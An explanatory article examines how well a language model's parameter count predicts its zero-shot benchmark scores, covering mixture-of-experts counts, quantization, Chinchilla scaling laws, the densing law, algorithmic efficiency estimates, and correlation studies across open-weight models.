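# Does Parameter Count Predict How Well a Language Model Performs Without Examples?

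## What do "parameter count" and "zero-shot performance" measure?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The calculation consists mostly of multiplying the input by large tables of numbers. These numbers start at random values, and training adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text until the predictions are good. Each number is a parameter, and the parameter count, or size, is how many the model has. The open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download and count, have from under a billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

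Developers often put a model's parameter count in its name, where "7B" means seven billion, and people use it to guess how good the model is. In a zero-shot task, the model gets a description of the task and an input but no solved examples. To judge how well parameter count predicts zero-shot performance, we first need to define both terms, because one model can have several parameter counts and several scores on the same test.

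### Total, active and stored size

A dense model uses all of its parameters to produce every token. Many of the largest current models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router network selects only a few of them to process each token. Such a model has a total parameter count, which is the number a computer must store, and an active count, which is the number used for any one token.

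The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published unusually detailed figures in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six models. The largest, 375B-A23B, has 379.2 billion parameters in total and 23.6 billion active ones. In most of its layers, the router picks 8 of 192 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token.

The two counts govern different costs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this with Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. It needs the memory of a 47B model and about the computation of a 13B one. (Its name suggests 56 billion, but the eight experts share the other parts of each layer.)

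It is harder to say whether total or active parameter count tracks quality better. The K2 Team trained a dense 32B model and a 36B mixture-of-experts model with under 5 billion active parameters on the same data, and the mixture came within a few points of the dense model on every benchmark. Total count was a much better guide for that pair, although the mixture also had a new attention design that may have helped it. According to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom increased total size between one model and its successor by going from 192 experts to 256, but kept the active count at 33 billion, so a chart of active parameters would show no difference in size between them.

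Developers count parameters differently, which adds some noise to comparisons. A model needs one table to turn tokens into numbers and usually another to turn numbers back into token probabilities, and some developers leave these tables out of the count. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 3.31 billion active parameters for a 31.75B mixture-of-experts model without the input table and 3.75 billion with it. The gap can be large for small models. The K2 model named 3.7B stores 5.06 billion parameters and the one named 7B stores 9.0 billion, because the counts in their names exclude both tables.

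Models also differ in the number of bits used to store each parameter. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, which saves memory and loses some precision but leaves the parameter count unchanged. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, needs about 75% less memory than the 16-bit original. For the largest K2 model the saving is nearer 70%, because the team compressed only the experts and the 4-bit format keeps an extra scaling factor for every 16 weights.

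| Format of the 375B-A23B model | Bits per expert weight | Memory for weights | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 706 GiB | 91.7 |
| FP8 | 8 | 364 GiB | 91.8 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 214 GiB | 91.2 |

Here compression barely lowered performance. But in another 4-bit format, the K2 Team's 3.7B model lost 6.9 points on average and its 0.9B model lost 5.3, while the 32B model lost none. So someone who runs a 4-bit copy of a small model on a laptop may see noticeably worse results than the model's published score.

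### Base, instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models

Two models of the same size can behave very differently depending on how their training ended. A base model has learned only to predict text. It may well follow a question with a second question, since lists of questions are common in text. The K2 Team released checkpoints from every stage of training, so anyone can try a 2026 base model by using the version of its 32B model from the end of pre-training.

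Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction. It includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model on instructions paired with good responses. One example is Google's Gemma 4 31B-it, where "it" stands for "instruction-tuned."

A reasoning model is trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that a checker marks as right), to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. One of the largest is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. According to its model card, Kimi K3 always does this "thinking", and users can set only the amount of effort.

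A distilled reasoning model is a smaller model, the student, trained on the written-out steps of a reasoning model, the teacher. The best-known ones date from 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its R1 model, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts. A current example is the K2 Team's finished 32B model. The team used no reinforcement learning and trained it on 270 billion tokens of demonstrations, generated mainly with two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

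These labels describe training, and they overlap more than they used to. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has a thinking and a non-thinking mode on the same weights, so a single parameter count has two sets of scores. The company also mixed instruction-style data into the later stages of pre-training, so a 2026 "base" model may have been trained on a good deal of data that resembles instruction tuning.

All of the models named so far are open-weight. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is available only through its maker's service, and the maker usually doesn't disclose its parameter count. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) faced this problem in *Much Ado about Prompting*, where they wanted to compare large and small models on text classification. They inferred from the suffix "nano" that GPT 5.4-nano was smaller than GPT 5.4.

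### How a zero-shot score comes about

Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026) ran a typical test in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*. They gave 19 open-weight models 994 abstracts of medical papers, one at a time, and asked whether each abstract stated a relationship between a given pathogen and a given disease. The zero-shot prompt contained the instruction, the abstract and a required answer format. The few-shot prompt added three or six solved examples. Few-shot prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, because the examples exist only in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes them through further training on labelled cases.

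The three methods give different scores, so a chart that mixes them is hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), solved examples raised the average score on a medical prediction task from 0.552 to 0.648, where guessing would score 0.5. Zero-shot prompts also vary, and Çelebi and Penczynski's ranged from a one-line description of the categories to a researcher's codebook of more than a thousand words. Readers also can't be sure that a model hasn't seen the test questions, because published questions leak into training data. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida addressed this in *JFinBench* (2026) by using Japanese finance exams from 2026, all held after the reported knowledge cutoff of every model they tested.

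The result of a zero-shot test can depend on the output budget, which is the limit on how much the model may write. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models on sorting user requests into categories. For example, the correct answer to "Set an alarm for 7am" was the label for setting an alarm. Each prompt contained a role description, the full list of valid labels, an output instruction and the request. The models could write at most 20 tokens, and the answer had to match the correct label exactly after a program removed capitals, articles and punctuation.

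A 20-token output limit leaves enough room for a label but not for a chain of reasoning. On one dataset, a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.000 because it reached the limit before giving an answer. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.686 under the same rules. A good part of this gap probably comes from the token limit, so comparing only these two scores would overstate the effect of size.

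A model can also lose points when a program can't extract the answer from its text. *PathOPEN* (2026), a test on images of diseased tissue, counted unreadable answers as wrong. Its program could read 12 of 20 answers from one reasoning model with a limit of 16 tokens, and 17 of 20 with a limit of 256. Sugiura and colleagues allowed far more, 131,072 tokens per answer. Khalid and colleagues scored their models both with unreadable answers counted as errors and with them excluded.

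The last step turns right and wrong answers into a number. Accuracy is the share of items the model got right, and it flatters a model when one answer is much more common than the other. In the data of Khalid and colleagues 70% of the abstracts stated no relationship, so a program that always answered "unrelated" would be 70% accurate and useless. F1 guards against this by combining precision (of the items the model labelled positive, the share that really are) with recall (of the items that really are positive, the share it found):

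F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each category, and a program that always answers "unrelated" would score about 0.41. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of each category, which gives that program 0.50, the same as coin-flipping. The best zero-shot model, Mistral-Small with 22 billion parameters, scored 0.81 on balanced accuracy and 0.80 on macro-F1. A much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on the task scored 0.64 on both.

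These evaluation choices can affect a score more than the storage format does. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the K2 Team reported 87.3% for its largest model under one evaluation setup and 85.8% under another. Cutting the expert weights from 16 bits to 4 under the second setup lowered the score by 0.4 points.

### What "predicts" can mean

Suppose eight models took the same zero-shot test. The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

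| Size (billions of parameters) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%), invented | 32 | 50 | 38 | 62 | 48 | 70 | 58 | 74 |

Larger models generally do better here. The correlation r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from -1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Researchers normally compute it against the logarithm of size, so that going from 1B to 2B parameters counts as the same step as going from 64B to 128B. That gives r = 0.82, compared with 0.70 for plain size. The rank correlation ρ compares only how the models rank by size and by performance, so it is 0.79 on either scale.

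R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictor accounts for. With one predictor and a straight-line fit, it equals the square of the correlation, r. Here it is 0.67, so size leaves a third of the variation unexplained. The slope is the rise in score as size increases, here 5 points per doubling, or about 16 points per tenfold increase.

None of these figures measures how far off a prediction for one model will be. For a new 10B model, the line predicts 53%, with a 90% prediction interval from 34% to 72%. This is the range that should contain a new model's score nine times out of ten if the scatter is roughly bell-shaped. The 90% range for the average score of 10B models is narrower, from 47% to 59%. More data would shrink the range for the average almost to nothing, but the prediction interval would stay about 30 points wide because individual models scatter that much around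 the line. So a trend can be strong and well established even though a particular model's size is a poor guide to its score.

Parameter count is also a weaker guide when two models are close in size. In the invented data, the larger model performs better in 23 of the 28 possible pairs, but in only four of the seven pairs of neighbours in size, such as 8B and 16B, which is barely better than chance. The correlation depends on the range of sizes for the same reason. With only the four models from 4B to 32B, r drops from 0.82 to 0.74. A high correlation across a hundredfold range of sizes is therefore a poor guide for choosing between a 7B and a 9B model.

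A slope can also include the effects of things other than size, since developers may give their larger models more text and better post-training. Comparing models within one family, meaning different sizes from one developer built with nearly the same data and method, removes much of this problem. The amount of training data can still vary within a family, though. The K2 Team pre-trained four of its six models on the same 22 trillion tokens, but used 5 trillion for the smallest and 15 trillion for the largest.

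## Why should a larger model score higher?

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text, so lower is better. Some developers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.08 is a perplexity of 8, which is equivalent on average to picking among eight equally likely tokens.

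More parameters give a model more room to store patterns and facts, which should lower its loss. A lower loss should then lead to more correct answers.

### Loss depends on size and on training text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the first step at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

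L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow. With α near 0.34, a model with ten times as many parameters still has almost half of the loss from limited size.

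In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of its charts, then excluded five outliers from their fit. The published constants matched these points poorly. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, as the DeepMind team later confirmed.

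| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The correction affects how developers should use a fixed amount of computation. The original constants imply that about 70 training tokens per parameter is best. The new ones imply about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's estimates from two other methods. For very large training runs, the re-fit leaves the best ratio uncertain, between 4 and 40.

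Now take models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Suppose a developer trains them either on 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, or on 15 trillion, the amount Meta used for Llama 3 8B in 2024. The re-fitted formula gives these losses:

| Training text | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 2.131 | 2.031 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 2.030 | 1.930 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 0.100 in both rows. Increasing the text fiftyfold also lowers it by about 0.100, so the small model trained on more text has about the same loss as the large model trained on less. With the original constants, the small model would have the lower loss, 1.952 compared with 1.999.

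Adding only parameters soon brings little improvement, though. On 300 billion tokens, the text penalty is 0.132 however many parameters the model has, so the loss can't fall below 1.949. The 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens is already below that. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D. With ten times the computation used to train the 70B model on 300 billion tokens, a developer could train a 700B model on the same text or another 70B model on 3 trillion tokens. The 700B model would reach a loss of 1.986, and the 70B model would reach 1.956.

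Three of the four losses in the table are extrapolations, because the reconstructed DeepMind runs listed in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) stop at 16.2 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. But DeepMind did check its conclusion at a larger scale. It had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on all 19 parts of a varied text collection. It also scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects.

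### A lower loss raises accuracy along an S-curve

Users care about right answers, and accuracy doesn't rise in proportion as the loss falls. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, described the relation with an S-shaped function:

S = d + c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l)))

S is the score and L is the loss. The constant d is the score from guessing, c is the distance from d to the ceiling, l is the loss at which the score is halfway between d and the ceiling, and γ sets the steepness (it is negative because scores rise as loss falls). While the loss is high, the score stays near d, and lowering the loss barely changes it. Around the midpoint, a small drop in loss raises the score a lot. Near the ceiling, the curve flattens again. The team fitted such curves to models with under 4 billion parameters, and the curves predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters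 quite well from their losses.

GPT-3 shows all the parts of this curve. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. That makes it a rare case in which size was nearly the only thing that changed. These were base models, and the team tested them zero-shot. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size. The individual tasks behaved very differently:

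| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 4.2 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap about a news story) | 70.8 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 49.7 | 62.4 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
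| ANLI, first round (does one statement follow from another?) | 33.4 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 | 34.6 |

Addition scores stayed low up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose sharply. Trivia scores rose throughout, by about 22 points from 1.3B to 13B and by about 22 more from 13B to 175B. ReCoRD scores were already near their ceiling, so the last and largest increase in size added only 1.2 points. On ANLI, which has three possible answers, even the largest model did hardly better than guessing.

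BoolQ doesn't fit the curve because its zero-shot score fell at the largest size. When the prompt included solved examples, the 175B model scored 77.5% against 70.2% for the 13B model, so it could do the task better than the smaller model but didn't when given only the instruction. Zero-shot scores depend on both understanding what the prompt asks for and being able to do it, and a larger base model isn't always better at understanding the prompt.

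Someone who knew only the sizes of these models could have guessed the average trend. Even given the 6.7B model's 2.5% on addition, they couldn't have guessed that addition scores would rise sharply in larger models and ANLI scores would not.

### The law describes one recipe at a time

All the runs behind DeepMind's main fit used the same text mixture, tokenization and basic model design, so the fitted constants are specific to that setup. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on web pages and on computer code. The best balance between parameters and tokens hardly changed, but losses were above 2 on web pages and below 1 on code, which is far more predictable. Training settings also affect the loss. A 680-million-parameter model reached a clearly lower loss with Chinchilla's optimizer set-up than with Gopher's.

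So the formula predicts only that if a developer trains two models in the same way on the same text, the larger one should have a lower loss. It gives no reason to expect one company's 13B model to beat another company's 7B model, since each company has its own values of E, A, B, α and β.

Loss also describes a model before post-training. Writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

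The effect also appears in open-weight models. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. The newer ones scored higher, and scores improved at 52% of the rate of the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% range 35% to 75%). If that is right, roughly half of the recent progress in these models came from something other than a lower loss, and a larger parameter count raises scores mainly by lowering the loss.

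### How newer small models catch up

Under the formula, one way for a small model to catch up is to train it on more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists how many training tokens developers have used per parameter: 1.7 for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla, 286 for Llama 2 7B and 1,875 for Llama 3 8B. The K2 Team's 0.9B model, trained on 5 trillion tokens, is at several thousand. This is wasteful by DeepMind's rule, but a model is trained once, while a larger model needs more compute every time it runs, so it makes sense to overtrain a small model that many people will use. Developers have also learned to select better text and design better models.

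Xiao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, proposed a single measure for all of these gains, called capability density. It is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by the given model's actual number of parameters. If a 4B model scores as well as the reference would at 12B, its density is 3.

To find the size that the reference model would need to reach a given score, the team built two curves. For the first, which maps size to loss, it trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, with 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and measured their loss on the worked answers to benchmark questions. Models that small mostly guess on the benchmarks, so the team used larger models of its own for the second, an S-curve that maps loss to score. The team can then convert any score to a loss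 and that loss to an effective size, assuming that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

The team then calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models released from February 2023 onwards, using five benchmarks: MMLU, hard reasoning puzzles (BBH), competition mathematics problems (MATH), and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP). Meta's first Llama model had a density below 0.1. By late 2024, Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months, a pattern the team named the densing law. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

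A year contains 12 / 3.3 = 3.6 doublings, and 2^3.6 is about 12. So the best model with about 6 billion parameters should match the score of the best 70B model from a year earlier. With the 3.5-month figure, the model would need 6.5 billion parameters. In the team's example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B about four months later with 35% of the parameters.

The law describes the best model available at each date, so an average 6B model will do worse. It also can't hold for long, because two years at this rate would shrink 70 billion parameters to under half a billion, and four years to about 3 million.

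### Objections to the densing law

Test questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models train on more text, including synthetic text that developers write with benchmarks in mind, so leakage has probably increased over time, which would look exactly like rising density. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to move to newly written tests. They left out instruction-tuned models because instruction data often resembles test questions, but noted that many developers now mix such data into pre-training as well. Until someone repeats the calculation on questions newer than the models, it is hard to say how much of the trend is due to leakage. Leakage is unlikely to explain all of it, since a thirtyfold rise in density is large and the scaling law independently predicts gains from extra text.

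The choice of reference model also matters, as the team said in a footnote. By a rough calculation with the DeepMind formula and its re-fitted constants, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need 19 billion parameters to match the loss of a 7B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives the 7B model a density of 2.7. With the original constants, which describe the same experiments, it would need 41 billion, for a density of 5.9. If a new reference curve multiplied every density by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change, so the trend is more reliable than any single density. But the curves flatten, and a reference curve with a different shape would change the densities of later, better models more than those of earlier ones, which would alter the doubling time.

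The same calculation shows that part of the rise in density comes from longer training. The 7B model reaches a density of 2.7 without any new ideas, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, however many the real model was trained on. The team attributes much of the trend to more and better training text, noting that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

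The evidence for zero-shot use is further limited because the team tested only HumanEval zero-shot and gave the models solved examples on the other four benchmarks. The gains also may not extend to every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no growth in density on questions about rare facts across 100 open-weight models.

### Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency

Other researchers measure progress by training computation instead of size. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave the first widely used estimate for language models, based on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to the restatement in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence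 Explosion* (2026), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year. As a check, the paper looked for individual models that matched an earlier model with less computation. The savings ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median near 10 times a year, but the paper had few cases and called the method unreliable. A post from December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measured how quickly developers match a leading model after its release. One commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient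 methods. Such models are easy to match with less computation, so the figure of 60 is weak evidence about the best methods of each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the published range as 3 to 60.

| Estimate | What shrinks while performance stays fixed | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training computation | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
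| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training computation | about 6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters | about 12 |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Computation to match an earlier leading model | about 60 |

The price estimate is closest to what someone running an open-weight model would notice, but it is based on only a few models over a short period.

These gains also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that for very small training runs, around 10^16 operations, ten years of new methods might have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with 22,000 in the usual estimate. Much of the progress came from the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, and its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation.

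The number of parameters needed to reach a given score has fallen faster than most estimates of the computation needed, partly because of overtraining. By the 6 × N × D rule, Meta used about 7 × 10^23 operations to train Llama 3 8B, and DeepMind used about 6 × 10^23 to train Chinchilla, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

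## How well does size predict scores across many open-weight models?

The scaling law describes models that one developer trains in one way. Open-weight models differ in developer, training method and release date, all of which also affect scores. In recent studies that cover a wide range of sizes, the correlation between size and score is usually about 0.7 to 0.8, so size accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the variation in scores. Among models of similar size the correlation is much weaker, and an early study found almost none.

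### An early study with almost no trend

*Small Language Models are Good Too* (Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues, 2024) tested 72 models with 77 million to 40 billion parameters on 15 text-classification datasets. The tasks included sorting news by topic, detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The prompts were short. For one news dataset, the prompt was the article followed by "is about", and the team compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible topics.

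Size and score had no significant correlation on 10 of the 15 datasets, and two more were borderline. Scores rose with size on a dataset about chemicals and diseases (r = 0.25) but fell on a hate-speech dataset (r = -0.15) and on film reviews (r = -0.29). The best model had under 1 billion parameters on five datasets, 1 to 4 billion on another five, and over 6 billion on the rest.

The study is fair evidence that size was a poor guide to zero-shot classification with the models of 2023, but it was also unlikely to detect a trend. On three datasets, even the best of the 72 models scored within 5 points of a program that always picks the most common category. Size can't predict which model does a task better if hardly any model can do it. Two of the three significant correlations, for hate speech and for chemicals and diseases, come from these datasets.

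The team also scored each model in several ways, for example by the raw probability of a label or by that probability relative to how common the label is anyway, and treated every score as a separate data point. The published p-values (the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relation) fit about 216 data points for a typical dataset, or three per model. But scores from the same model aren't independent. With one data point for each of the 72 models, the p-value for hate speech would rise from 0.03 to about 0.2. The extra scores also pull the correlation towards zero, because a model's score varies between methods while its size stays the same.

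A large number of data points can also make a trivial effect look important. Pooling all datasets, the team found a statistically significant correlation of -0.04 between size and score for decoder-only models, the design that nearly all current language models use. The team suggested that too many parameters could harm these models, but size accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in scores.

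### Recent studies find a clear trend and a lot of scatter

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 models from five families short stories based on a psychology test. In each story, one character puts an object in one place, such as a box, and another moves it to a second place, such as a basket. The first character either sees the move or is away. The story stops at a phrase like "John thinks the book is in the", and the model is right if it gives the higher probability to the place where the first character should think the object is. The models had up to 32 billion parameters. They averaged 56.4% correct, against 50% for guessing, and the best scored 74.5%. People scored 82.7%.

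The team then predicted each model's accuracy from its size, its amount of training text and whether it was a base or an instruction-tuned model. Together these accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.44). Only size had a significant effect, with accuracy rising about 8 points per tenfold increase (95% range roughly 4 to 12). Size alone can't account for more of the variation than all three predictors together, so its correlation with accuracy was at most 0.66. The best model was the 13B OLMo 2, which beat the 32B OLMo 2.

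In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) used a simpler task. They asked models to count a row of identical items, and lengthened the row until the model no longer gave the exact number most of the time. The task tests what they call task modeling, the ability to keep track of something that changes at every step but isn't recorded in any single step. Among 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. For the 103 models whose size is public, the rank correlation between total parameter count and this limit was 0.69.

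*HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested language models on 28 practical tasks with software that simulates particle collisions, including writing input files and finding errors in logs. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1. Of the 42 model set-ups, 34 had a published size, from 0.27 to 675 billion parameters. Among those 34, the rank correlation between size and average score was 0.74. But two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scored 0.815 and 0.336, a difference over 70% as large as that between the best and worst of all 42 set-ups.

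Much of that gap probably comes from how Phi-4 Reasoning Plus writes its answers. For five of the requests, Singh and Vempati asked for the answer in two formats, once in the software's own command syntax and once as named fields to fill in. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus was the only model whose average fell with named fields, and three of its five answers in that format contained no readable fields. The ordinary Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, passed all five.

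Sugiura and colleagues found the strongest correlation between size and score of these studies, r = 0.82, but they tested only nine open-weight models on their 2026 Japanese finance exams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.1%, while three models with about a trillion parameters each, about twice its size, scored 58.2% to 62.1%.

A correlation measured on a few models is uncertain, so the last column of this table gives a 95% range for the true correlation. The range comes from a standard approximation that uses only the measured correlation and the number of models.

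| Study | Models with known size | Task | Correlation with size | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepagnol and colleagues | 72 | 15 classification datasets | -0.29 to 0.25, by dataset | |
| Trott and colleagues | 41 | False beliefs in stories | at most 0.66 | |
| Dai and Fan | 103 | Counting identical items | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Singh and Vempati | 34 | Particle-physics software | 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.86 |
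| Sugiura and colleagues | 9 | Japanese finance exams | 0.82 | 0.34 to 0.96 |

The bottom three ranges overlap, so these figures don't show that size matters more for finance exams than for counting. The ranges are also too narrow because their calculation treats every model as independent. Two of Sugiura and colleagues' nine models are Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI made by giving K3 further post-training. Both have 2.8 trillion parameters and score high, so two of the points at the top end of the trend come from one training run.

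Singh and Vempati counted Llama 3.3 70B twice, once on their own workstation and once through an online service, but this hardly matters among 34 points. A bigger problem is that the 34 set-ups come from only about ten lineages, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and models in one lineage share much of their data and method. If each lineage counted as a single case, the range would be about 0.2 to 0.93. That is too wide, since models within a lineage differ, so the real uncertainty lies somewhere between the two ranges.

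Compression may have steepened their trend a little. They ran the local models compressed, at 4 bits per parameter wherever they recorded the format, and the K2 Team's tests showed that compression can hurt small models more than large ones.

### A narrower range of sizes gives a weaker correlation

The correlation also depends on the range of sizes a study includes. Suppose the correlation between size and score is 0.8 across a wide range of models. Size then accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in scores, and other differences between models account for 0.36. If a study includes only models whose sizes are half as spread out, as measured by the standard deviation of the logarithm of size, the variance due to size falls to a quarter, 0.16, because it depends on the square of the spread. The other 0.36 stays the same. Size then accounts for 0.16 out of 0.52, or 31%, and the correlation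 falls to √0.31, about 0.55.

Statisticians call this range restriction. The general formula is

r' = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation over the full range, r' is the correlation over the narrower range, and u is the narrower spread divided by the full spread.

Size probably predicts scores less well for someone whose computer can run only a narrow range of models. Singh and Vempati's correlation of 0.74 comes from models that differ in size by a factor of 2,500. Models with 4 to 32 billion parameters cover about a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale. If sizes are spread evenly on that scale, the standard deviation of log size among these models is 0.27 times that of the full set. The expected correlation is then 0.28, so size would account for about 8% of the variation in their scores. This estimate is approximate because it treats a rank correlation as an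 ordinary one.

The formula assumes that the trend is a straight line with the same scatter at every size. Real trends often flatten, which weakens the correlation among large models even more. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) provides an example. It tested whether ordinary open-weight models could match Jev, a closed commercial model that picks one of several listed options. The prompt labelled the options A, B, C, etc., and the letter the model gave the highest probability was taken as its answer. The models wrote no text, so they couldn't lose points by running out of tokens or using the wrong format. The scores below are average zero-shot accuracies over seven datasets with 9,212 questions.

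| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 | 88.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (3 billion active) | 35 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 (3 billion active) | 35 | 86.7 |

Across all ten models, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of size is 0.94. Among the six models with at least 12 billion parameters, it is -0.29, so the larger ones tend to do slightly worse. The narrower range of sizes alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.6. Geuter and colleagues concluded that from about 12 billion parameters up, the model family matters as much as size.

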